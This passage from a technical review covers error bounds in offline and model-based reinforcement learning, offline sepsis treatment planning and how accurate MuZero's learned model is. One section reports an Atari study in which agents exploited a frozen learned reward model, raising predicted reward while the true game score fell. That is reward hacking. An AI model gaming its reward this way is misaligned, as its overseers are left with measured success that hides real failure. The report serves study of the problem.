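In a plan with several steps, one wrong prediction leads to another. In the hospital example, a model that extrapolates from milder cases might predict that a very sick patient's blood pressure will recover without vasopressors. The next predicted state then combines normal blood pressure with the laboratory results of a dying patient. Few real patients look like that, so the second prediction is based on even less data than the first.

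*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) measures this drift by the overlap between the true and the imagined probabilities of each state. If the model misplaces at most 5% of the probability at each step, at least 95% of the overlap remains after each step. At least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, remains after 10 steps, and at least about 36% after 20. These figures assume that the 5% limit holds in every state, including those missing from the records. If the model is worse in those states, the overlap can shrink faster.

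### How errors in reward and dynamics add up

The *simulation lemma* is the standard bound on the resulting error in a policy's value. Let e be the largest error in the predicted reward, m the largest share of the next-state probability that the model misplaces, and γ the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1,

|true value − predicted value| ≤ e / (1 − γ) + γm / (1 − γ)²

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is also the highest possible value, which a policy reaches by earning a reward of 1 at every step.

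An error in the reward counts once per step, so its term grows in proportion to the horizon. An error in the dynamics can happen at any step and put the agent in the wrong state, which may affect every later reward, so its term grows with the square of the horizon. The table shows the possible effect of an error of 0.01 in either model alone.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Reward error of 0.01 | Dynamics error of 0.01, standard bound | Dynamics error of 0.01, Lobel and Parr's bound |
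|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 50 |

The standard bound is too pessimistic over long horizons because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. Lobel and Parr corrected this and proved that no tighter bound is possible. A simple example reaches their bound. Each step a patient spends in a stable condition gives a reward of 1, but every step also carries a 1% chance of a permanent decline to a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a model that omits this risk predicts a value of 100, while the true value is about 50.

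*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward error is less severe than dynamics error. This holds for errors of equal size, but an unseen action can have a reward error far above 0.01. If a policy can collect a false reward of 1 at every step, all of its predicted value comes from reward error.

The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its true value. Lobel and Parr double this bound to limit the regret of planning with the model, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one the planner chooses.

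The largest error is a crude measure because it may occur at a state-action pair that the policy never visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average dynamics error over the pairs that the policy visits in the model. In the earlier example, one pair makes up 0.1% of the dataset but 10% of a policy's visits. If the model is completely wrong about that pair, it adds only 0.001 to the average error on the data but 0.1 to the average error for that policy. If the predicted reward at such a pair is high, a planner will favour policies that visit it often.

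*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference between true and predicted value as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's path. For a policy chosen without the model, some of these errors will probably be positive and others negative, so they can cancel. A planner selects for high predicted value, so it favours paths on which the errors add up to an overestimate.

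### Can a good enough model rule this out?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that nearly every imperfect dynamics model is exploitable if the policies compared include all small adjustments to some policy's action probabilities. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value. Comparing only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

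The theorem says that a reversed pair exists, which doesn't mean that a planner will find it or that the difference will matter. The paper therefore also asks when a model can't reverse two policies by more than a tolerance ε, meaning that reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. With m as before, it guarantees this if the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/m)]

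For a tolerance of 1 and a dynamics error m of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing m to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times as accurate allows planning about nine times as far. But m is the largest error over all state-action pairs, and the error for an unseen action could be as high as 1, which would reduce the safe horizon to 2 steps.

### Value estimates built on other estimates

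Many algorithms avoid long imagined sequences by learning the value of each state-action pair from the value of the next one:

value of (s, a) ← reward + γ × value of (s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. Researchers call updating one value estimate from another *bootstrapping*. The dataset contains s′, but it may not contain a′ in that state. If it doesn't, the value on the right has never been corrected against recorded data.

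Suppose the best recorded action in s′ is worth 0.6, and the network gives an unseen action 0.8. The policy switches to the unseen action. If the discount factor is 0.95 and the immediate reward is zero, the update gives the preceding state-action pair a value of 0.76, instead of the 0.57 it would get from the recorded action. One step further back, the values are 0.72 and 0.54. The error reaches even states where every action has plenty of data. It can also grow, because the network shares parameters between similar inputs, so raising the earlier pair's value may raise the unseen action's value too. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how value estimates in offline learning often grow without limit while the policy's real performance collapses.

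A dynamics model does not fully solve this problem, even though it lets the algorithm simulate the unseen action. Most methods start each simulated rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps to keep errors from compounding. Suppose the recorded states are positions from 0 to 10 on a line, each step covers at most 1, and rollouts last 5 steps. A position of 14.5 is reachable only on the last step. The algorithm uses the estimated value of 14.5 to update the value of the position before it, but no rollout continues from 14.5, so nothing corrects that estimate. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*.

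One experiment replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged. If model error were the only problem, performance should have improved. The experiment used MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes uncertain predictions, on nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots. On five of the nine, the score fell by more than 80%. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, it fell from 115.2 to 7.7, where 100 is roughly expert level. Scores on the three datasets for a robot called HalfCheetah changed much less, by between +1% and −22%.

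Sims and colleagues argue that the penalty for uncertainty had been keeping the untrained values low by accident, and that perfect dynamics left no uncertainty to penalize. They tested this directly in a small two-dimensional environment by inserting the correct values at edge-of-reach states. These made up only 0.4% of the states in training, but correcting their values solved the problem. Sims and colleagues note that learned dynamics models are already very accurate on the robot benchmark. Where the dynamics are harder to learn, errors in the model and errors in the values may both matter.

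### A frozen reward model in Atari games

The best-known demonstration of a learned reward going wrong is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Agents were trained on nine video games without seeing the score. The dynamics were real, and only the reward was predicted. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, each between two clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments a program made the comparisons using the true score, so human misjudgement could not affect them. New comparisons were added as the agent's behaviour changed.

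The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose steeply during training while the true score fell, because the agent had found behaviour to which the model assigned too much reward. The published curves for these three games show one training run each.

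The frozen model learned from a stored set of comparisons, which did not adequately cover the situations the new agent reached. This reward model took only the screen image as input and never saw the agent's actions, so the comparisons fell short in the screens they covered. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the result and explains that without new feedback, nobody can correct the loopholes an agent discovers. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. With continuing feedback, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but new comparisons could then correct the model.

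The other six games had no comparable collapse, so a frozen reward model does not always fail. It failed in the three games that the researchers had added because they are hard to explore.

### Planning sepsis treatment from hospital records

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, divided into four-hour blocks and 750 patient states. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Survival was highest among patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations.

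Such a record can be thin. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study has 25 dose combinations and an average stay of 13 blocks. By a rough calculation, 750 states would make 18,750 state-action pairs, with an average of about 12 blocks per pair. Doctors mostly use a few usual doses, so many pairs with other doses would have only a handful of blocks or none.

The optimizer's curse can affect a planner even without extrapolation if some doses were rarely given. Suppose that in one state the usual dose has a true survival rate of 80%, measured on hundreds of patients. Ten other doses have a true rate of 70%, and doctors gave each to four patients. The chance that all four survive is 24% for any one rare dose, but the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 94%. When that happens, a planner that picks the dose with the highest recorded rate will choose a rare dose, and survival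 will fall by 10 percentage points. Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm made a related mistake when it recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

Better survival among patients whose doses matched a policy's advice is weak evidence that the policy is good, because a harmful policy can produce the same pattern. For example, a policy might withhold vasopressors from everyone, while doctors withhold them only from 800 mild patients, of whom 95% survive, and give high doses to 200 severe patients, of whom 60% survive. Survival is then 95% where treatment matched the policy and 60% where it differed, even if the policy would have killed most of the severe patients. Studies can adjust for severity, but only as far as the records capture it.

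None of this shows that the AI Clinician's advice was wrong. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still under debate, and describes the system as a proof of concept. Later research used 24 patient scenarios to test how its recommendations affect the doses that doctors prescribe. In some scenarios its advice resembled the original treatment, and in others it agreed with that treatment on only one of the two drugs. Such a test can show whether doctors follow the advice, but finding out whether they should follow it would require a trial with real patients.

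## How much improvement can a stored dataset support?

A more careful planner would avoid some of the mistakes described so far, such as preferring a rare dose after a lucky run of four survivors. No method could remove all the regret, because the records lack the necessary information. The earlier example shows how much regret would remain. In its 1,000 records, the behaviour policy took action A 950 times, action B 50 times and action C never.

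### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose action A gives an average reward of 0.50 and action B gives 0.60. In one possible world, action C always gives a reward of 1, and in the other it always gives 0. The behaviour policy never takes C, so any set of records is equally likely in both worlds. A learning rule depends only on the records, so it must choose C with the same probability, p, in both worlds. The remaining probability should go to B, because A has a lower average reward than B in both.

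If C gives a reward of 1, it is the best action and every choice of B loses 0.4, so the expected regret is 0.4 × (1 − p). If C gives a reward of 0, B is the best action and every choice of C loses 0.6, so the expected regret is 0.6 × p. Raising p reduces the first regret and increases the second, and both equal 0.24 at p = 0.4. Any other p makes one of them larger, so no rule can guarantee an expected regret below 0.24.

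| Rule | Value if C pays 1 | Value if C pays 0 | Regret if C pays 1 | Regret if C pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.095 |
| Always B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C with probability 0.4, otherwise B | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten million more records from the same behaviour policy would not lower this figure, since none of them would contain C. A larger network or a longer search would not lower it either, because both rely on the same records.

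The mixture in the last row has the smallest worst-case regret, but few people would want to use it, because it earns 0.36 if C's reward is 0, and the behaviour policy already earns 0.505. Someone replacing a working policy usually cares more about improving on it than about worst-case regret, and the records support a guarantee of improvement. Choosing B earns 0.60 in both worlds, 0.095 more than the behaviour policy. No rule can guarantee a larger improvement, because nothing earns more than 0.60 if C's reward is 0.

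A rule can take C with probability p and still be guaranteed to match the behaviour policy if 0.6 × (1 − p) is at least 0.505, which allows p to be up to about 16%. At that limit, the worst-case regret falls from 0.40 to 0.34.

These figures apply when the means of A and B are known. With 1,000 records, the difference of 0.10 between them has a standard error of 0.07, so a learner could easily pick the wrong one. With 100,000 records, the standard error is 0.007. More records of the same kind therefore make the improvement of 0.095 almost certain, but they do not change the 0.24.

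The unavoidable regret also depends on how often a decision offers an action like C. If only one decision in ten does, and the other nine have no gap, no rule can avoid an average regret of 0.024 per decision. Kidambi and colleagues proved a similar result for multi-step problems in which a small share of the best policy's visits are to state-action pairs missing from the data. They construct a problem in which every policy learned from the data alone falls short of the best one by an amount that matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the most their own method could lose with unlimited records.

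### How support enters a regret bound

In their paper on robot world models, Kim and colleagues give a bound that combines the accuracy of a model with the support of the data. For a planner that makes one choice per scene,

regret ≤ ε × ‖α* − α‖ + average of (predicted value of the best action − predicted value of the planner's choice)

Here α is the planner's density ratio for each action, and α* is the density ratio of the best policy. The double bars stand for the root mean square over the behaviour policy's data. The model's error, ε, is also a root mean square over this data, but it excludes any error that is the same for all actions in a scene, because such an error doesn't change their ranking.

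The last term is the predicted value the planner gives up by not taking the best action. It is never positive for a planner that always takes the action with the highest prediction, but it can be positive for one designed to stay close to the behaviour policy.

The bound comes from splitting the true value of each action into the model's prediction and its error. The predictions produce the last term. The errors produce the average of the difference in density ratios times the error, which cannot exceed the root mean square of the difference times the root mean square of the error.

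For a policy that always takes B, the density ratio is 20 on the 5% of records that show B and 0 on the rest. The mean square is 0.05 × 400 = 20, and its square root is 4.47. For a policy that always takes A, the same calculation gives 1.03. For a policy that always takes C, the ratio is 1 divided by 0, so the result is infinite. As with importance weighting, an average over the records alone would give 0 for C, so any practical check must test separately for missing actions.

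When A and B are the only options, we can use the bound to prove that a planner chooses correctly. Suppose B is best, ε is 0.02 and the planner picks the option with the higher predicted reward. If it chose A, the density ratios would differ by 20 on the B records and by 1.05 on the A records, with a root mean square of 4.59. The bound on its loss would then be 0.02 × 4.59, or about 0.09. But A is worse than B by 0.10, so the planner must have chosen B.

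Now suppose C is also available and gives a reward of 1. The best policy has an infinite density ratio, so the bound is infinite for any planner that doesn't always take C, however small the measured ε is. More records reduce ε but don't change the density ratios, so the guarantee eventually becomes useful if ε is multiplied by 4.59, but not if it is multiplied by infinity.

The bound involves the best policy, which is unknown, so Kim and colleagues instead compare the planner with each fixed action in turn, a test they can estimate from the data.

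*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which is credited with the bound, requires the density ratio to have a finite mean square for its guarantees to hold. If an action has several parts, this condition applies to the whole combination. Suppose each record shows pushes on 10 objects, and the behaviour policy chose independently between two equally likely pushes for each object. Each push appears in about half of the records, but if a new policy always chooses one particular combination of all 10, that combination has a density ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

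### Covering one policy or all of them

For decisions over several steps, the theory uses the coverage measure introduced earlier, which is called a *concentrability coefficient*. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of a pair's share of the policy's visits to its share of the dataset.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, distinguish two ways of using the concentrability coefficient. *Single-policy concentrability* is the coefficient of one policy, usually the best one. *All-policy concentrability* is the largest coefficient of any policy. In the example, the coefficient is 1.05 for always taking A, 20 for always taking B and infinite for always taking C. All-policy concentrability is therefore infinite whether C's reward is 0 or 1. Single-policy concentrability for the best policy is 20 if C's reward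 is 0 and infinite if it is 1.

Much of the older theory required all-policy concentrability to be finite. This is a strange requirement for a hospital's records, which would have to include every dose that any policy might give, even doses that every doctor knows to be harmful. With single-policy concentrability, the records need to cover only what a good policy would do. Single-policy concentrability equals 1 when the data come from the best policy, and it rises as more of the data come from other behavior.

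### What pessimism guarantees

*Pessimism* lets a learner benefit from data that cover only the best policy well, even though the learner does not know which policy that is. It scores each action at the low end of the range consistent with the data. If w is the margin of error for an action, so that the true mean lies within w of the estimate, the action's score is the estimate minus w. The learner takes the action with the highest score.

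To compare the chosen action with any other action, say B, we need three steps:

true value of the choice ≥ score of the choice ≥ score of B ≥ true value of B − 2 × (margin for B)

The first step holds because a score never exceeds the true value, the second because the learner picked the highest score, and the third because B's estimate is at most one margin too low and its score is one margin below that estimate. The other actions' margins do not appear. A poorly recorded action can't mislead the learner, but a planner that ranks actions by their estimates alone can choose one whose estimate happens to be too high.

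Rashidinejad and colleagues use a margin of √(log(2 × number of actions / δ) / (2 × number of records of the action)), where δ is the accepted chance that some margin is too narrow. An action with no records gets an estimate of 0 and a margin of 1. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records, the scores are 0.45 for A, 0.38 for B and −1 for C, so the learner chooses A. A's value of 0.50 is slightly below the behaviour policy's 0.505. With 10,000 records and the same sample means, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.53, so the learner chooses B.

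In general, if k is the concentrability coefficient of the comparison policy and N is the number of records, the learner falls short of that policy by at most roughly √(k/N), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For B, where k is 20, the paper's formula gives a shortfall of at most 0.20 with 10,000 records and 0.02 with a million, each with at least 90% probability. The comparison policy doesn't have to be the best one. In the world where C gives a reward of 1, the learner can still use the records to do nearly as well as B.

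They also show that choosing the action with the highest average reward can fail even when the best action makes up over 90% of the data, because a rare action may have a high average by luck. They prove that for every dataset size from 500 records up, there is a problem with such data where this rule has an expected regret of almost 0.3. With pessimism, the regret shrinks towards zero as the number of records grows.

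No method can do much better in general. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when k is at least 2, every method has an expected regret of at least a constant times √(k/N) in some problem. As k grows, this lower bound rises to a constant that more records cannot reduce, which agrees with the two-world argument. When k is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and picking the most common action does better still, with a regret that shrinks exponentially. But this rule, which would pick A here, works only for a single state and fails completely once k exceeds 2.

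For decisions over several steps, with S states and a discount factor γ, the guarantee for pessimism scales as √(Sk / ((1 − γ)⁵N)). The lower bound scales as √(S(k − 1) / ((1 − γ)³N)) + S / ((1 − γ)²N). Its second term covers states where the best action is missing from the data by chance, and it remains even if the data come from the best policy. For large k, the two bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the number of records needed, which is 100 when γ = 0.9. Rashidinejad and colleagues believe that a better method could close this gap.

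In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) reach a similar guarantee without assuming any coverage. They split a planner's regret into errors along the learned policy's path and errors along the best policy's path. Pessimism removes the errors along the learned policy's path, which the optimizer's curse would otherwise inflate. The regret is then at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. If that path includes an action like C, the margin there is as wide as the range of possible values, so the guarantee still holds but is too weak to be useful.

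### Why the limit lies above the behaviour policy

In the original example, the behaviour policy earns 0.505 because it mixes A and B. A learner that identifies the better of the two can earn 0.60, so a policy learned from stored data can outperform the one that generated it. The table shows how the guaranteed gain depends on the mixture when the means are known.

| Share of B in the data | Value of the behaviour policy | Best value that the data can guarantee | Guaranteed gain |
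|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.505 | 0.60 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

All three datasets have the same limit, because the limit depends on the best covered action, not on how well the behaviour policy performed. The first dataset allows the largest gain, but it also requires the most records to establish that B is better. The last dataset comes from the best of the three policies and allows no guaranteed gain, because it contains no variation to learn from.

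An algorithm can sometimes guarantee a smaller regret than the behaviour policy's even when the best policy's coefficient is infinite. For example, if C's reward is 1, the coefficient is infinite, yet choosing B has a regret of 0.40, compared with 0.495 for the behaviour policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can guarantee this improvement when the coefficient is infinite. That is too strong as a general rule, but it does apply to datasets like the last one in the table, where the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

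### Joining good steps from different records

When a task has several steps, a learned policy can beat every person in the record, even if nobody followed that policy from start to finish. Suppose two doctors each treat half of the patients. On the first day, doctor 1 gives drug X, which stabilizes 90% of patients, and doctor 2 gives drug Y, which stabilizes 60%. On the second day, doctor 1 gives drug V and doctor 2 gives drug U. Among stable patients, 70% survive on V and 90% survive on U. Among unstable patients, 30% survive on either drug.

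Doctor 1's overall survival rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Doctor 2's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, also 66%. But a planner can combine one doctor's first-day treatment with the other's second-day treatment. Giving X and then U raises the survival rate to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%.

No patient in the records received X followed by U, so the density ratio for the whole sequence is infinite. The records cover individual state-action pairs much better. On the first day, the policy gives X to all patients, and half of the recorded patients received it, so the ratio is 2. On the second day, 90% of patients under the policy are stable and receive U, compared with 30% in the records, so the ratio is 3. The concentrability coefficient is the largest of these ratios, so it is only 3. Theorists therefore usually state their guarantees in terms of state-action pairs.

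Joining records works only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If X stabilized patients but also caused kidney damage that nobody recorded, U might be dangerous after X and harmless after Y. Every recorded patient who received U had previously received Y, so the dataset would not show this danger. A more detailed state would avoid this mistake, but the two doctors' patients might then have no states in common, so their records could not be joined.

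### When each record has only one score

In the example with two doctors, a patient's survival can be the reward for the last step. Other records contain a single score for a whole sequence, and every step may have contributed to it. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) examines whether coverage of state-action pairs is still enough in this case.

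The score only needs to equal the sum of the step rewards on average. The method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded scores, then evaluates policies pessimistically. Besides coverage, it needs sufficiently rich sets of candidate reward and value functions. The number of sequences it needs to get within a given distance of the best policy grows with the concentrability coefficient and with the fourth power of the number of steps, H. Doubling the length of the task therefore requires about 16 times as many sequences.

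Ren and Xie prove that no method can avoid this dependence on length. Their hard cases have only two actions, a coefficient of at most 2 and deterministic dynamics, so the difficulty comes from reducing many rewards to one number, not from poor coverage or uncertain dynamics. This reduction adds a factor of H compared with seeing the reward at each step. They also show that the main dependence on length and coverage stays the same if people only indicate which of two sequences they prefer instead of giving scores, provided that the preferences follow a standard statistical model.

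The result is very different if a sequence counts as a success only when every step is correct. Suppose one of two actions is right at each of 20 steps and the behaviour policy picks at random. Only about one sequence in a million succeeds, and a failure does not show which step went wrong. Coverage still looks excellent, because every correct state-action pair has a ratio of 2. Ren and Xie prove that for this kind of goal, the number of sequences needed can grow like 2^H. They also identify goals between these extremes, where the number needed depends on how much the final score reveals about individual steps.

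### When unseen actions share features with recorded ones

The two-world argument lets C pay anything from 0 to 1. If we know more about C, the unavoidable regret is smaller. For a range from l to u that includes B's value of 0.60, it is

(u − 0.60) × (0.60 − l) / (u − l)

With l = 0 and u = 1, this gives 0.24 again. Under the earlier smoothness assumption, a limit of 0.2 per unit of dose puts C between 0.40 and 0.80 and reduces the unavoidable regret to 0.10. A limit of 0.1 per unit reduces it to 0.05.

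A linear model can use records of some actions to estimate the reward of another. Suppose A, B and C are doses of 1, 2 and 3, and the mean reward really is linear in the dose. C's mean is then twice B's mean minus A's mean, or 2 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.70. Every new record of A or B provides information about C, and the standard error of C's estimate falls from 0.14 with 1,000 records to 0.014 with 100,000. With enough records, a learner could safely choose C and earn 0.10 more than with B.

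Jin and colleagues extend this idea to decisions over several steps. They assume that the rewards and the probabilities of the next states are both linear in a known list of features. Their margin for an action with the feature vector φ is proportional to

√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded actions, plus a small constant that keeps it invertible. The margin is narrow if the data contain plenty of variation in the direction of φ, whether or not they contain the action itself. Without the small constant, the formula gives 9.0/√N for C and 4.47/√N for B, where N is the number of records. The infinite weight on C has become one that is only about twice as large as B's.

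If the data cover the feature directions that the best policy uses, the method's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded sequences. Provably, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

All of this assumes linearity. The curve from the earlier section also passes through the means of A and B, but gives 0.10 for C. If such curves are possible, the records are again consistent with C being either the best action or the worst.

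### When the right kind of model is still not enough

In ordinary prediction, a learner can succeed with a moderate amount of data if the data are varied enough and the true function is among those it considers. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that these two conditions are not enough for decisions over many steps.

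"What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?" assumes that the value of every policy is exactly linear in d known features, and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares works well for a single step. For H steps, however, every method needs at least about (d/2)ᴴ records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability. With 20 features and 10 steps, this is about 10 billion records. So many are needed because the estimate for each step relies on the estimate for the next, and each stage can multiply the error. If the error doubled at every step, it would be 1,024 times as large after 10 steps.

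Choosing a policy can be just as hard as evaluating one. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 0.5 and stop or enter one of these hard problems. To choose well, it has to know what the hard problem is worth.

Jin and colleagues avoid this result by making a stronger assumption, that rewards and transitions are both linear. Every step of the calculation then produces another linear function. Wang and colleagues assume only that the true values are linear, so the intermediate estimates can fall outside the set of functions the learner considers.

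Their data cover all feature directions, but not necessarily all states. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show that even full coverage of states and actions is not enough to solve the problem. In their construction, all-policy concentrability is at most 16, there are two actions, and the learner considers only two possible value functions, one of which is correct for every policy. Yet the number of records needed to find a good policy grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of states. With camera images, there are so many possible states that no realistic dataset would be large enough.

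The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, where the dataset includes states that no policy can reach from the start. An online learner would never encounter these states, but in a stored dataset they create misleading patterns about the states that matter. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data collected by real policies, where the misleading states are reachable but rare. The number of records must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon.

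This obstacle is different from the absence of action C. With finitely many states and actions and full coverage, enough records would reveal the best policy. The guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues also depends on the number of states, and researchers had hoped that a correct set of value functions would remove that dependence. The usual way to remove it is to require *completeness*, which means that for any function in the set, the reward plus that function's discounted value for the best next action is also in the set. Adding a single function to the set can break this condition, so a more flexible model does not necessarily help.

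## How far do MuZero-style agents improve by planning with a learned model?

In games, researchers can measure how much an agent gains from planning, and they can often compare its learned model with the true rules. The best-known agent that plans with a learned model is MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2020. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, needs a perfect simulator to plan (*Finding the Time to Think*, 2026). MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned model and still matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

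### How MuZero searches and learns

MuZero has three networks. The first encodes the current state, such as the last few screens of a video game, as a list of numbers called the *latent state*. The second, the dynamics model, takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a reward. The third takes a latent state and outputs its value and the *policy prior*, a probability for each action.

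To choose an action, MuZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of imagined futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current latent state. At every latent state z along the way, it follows the action a with the highest score:

Q(z, a) + c × P(a | z) × √(Σ N(z, b)) / (1 + N(z, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took the action, P is the policy prior, and N counts the simulations that took an action. The sum runs over all actions b. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of simulations. When a simulation reaches a new latent state, the value network estimates the return from that state, and the search updates Q along the path. In play, the agent usually takes the action with the highest N.

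The second term in the score is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. Suppose the usual action has a prior of 0.97 and a value of 0.5, while three other actions each have a prior of 0.01 and an initial value estimate of 0. The search then runs about 1,600 simulations before trying any of the other three. If all four actions had a prior of 0.25, it would try another one after four simulations.

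To train its networks, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs the dynamics model through the same actions for several steps. It then adjusts all three networks together so that the predicted rewards better match the real ones, the predicted values better match the next few real rewards plus a later value estimate, and the policy prior better matches the visit counts from the search. The latent states don't have to reproduce the next screen. Because the prior learns from the search, each new search starts from a better prior.

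Another technique, *Reanalyse*, reruns the search on old states with the newest networks, which gives the prior better targets without new play. But these search results come from the learned model, and the only real rewards and next states are those that followed recorded actions.

### How accurate is the model for unusual actions?

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, although their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so each action sequence had one true total reward to compare with the prediction.

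These agents collected their own data, so the behaviour policy was the agent's own search, and new play could correct the model during training.

The first test measured how well each model predicted the value of its own agent's policy. Errors were close to zero over very short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout).

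The second test covered every action sequence of 8 steps in Cart Pole and 4 steps in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, which gives 2⁸ = 256 sequences for each state. He and colleagues ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to take them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and throughout training. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with more training, possibly because the policy came to concentrate on fewer actions.

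Many unlikely sequences are plainly bad, so errors on them might do little harm. He and colleagues therefore ran a third test with sensible policies, using models saved early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents reached later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the errors were large, so planning with the early model would have been a poor way to find those better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer.

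### Search with and without the policy prior

To see how these errors affect planning, the same study ran the tree search with the learned model and with the true rules. It tested each version with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability and so doesn't steer the search toward any of them. To isolate the dynamics model's contribution, the study replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model.

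| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than with the true rules | Beat the policy prior alone, but by much less than with the true rules |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the policy prior alone, but by much less than with the true rules |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but did not beat the policy prior alone |

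A good policy prior speeds up any search, even one that uses the true rules, so part of its benefit is saved effort. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior made a larger difference with the learned model than with the true rules, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap. He and colleagues also found that, early in training on Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors along the simulated paths were smaller when the prior guided the search. The prior had been learned from the behaviour policy's choices, so it kept the search near actions whose outcomes the model predicted well.

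This protection also limits improvement because, in the example with four actions, the search rarely tests an action with a prior of 0.01, whether that action is a trap or the best one.

In ordinary play, with the value network restored, MuZero did much better when it searched than when it followed the policy prior alone, though some of that gain may come from the value network. He and colleagues suggest that learning the dynamics may help MuZero mainly by giving it a richer representation of values and policies, and less by helping it search for new behaviour.

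*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) gives more favourable evidence of how MuZero generalizes. It trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels. After 30 million frames of play, MuZero outperformed earlier methods that had trained on 200 million. The techniques that improved these results helped less when a simulated robot arm faced entirely new tasks. The agents also collected their own data, and new levels mainly test the agent in unfamiliar states. The moves that work there may be ones the agent has practised many times, so the results don't show that the model is accurate for moves the agent avoids.

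### MuZero with only stored Atari games

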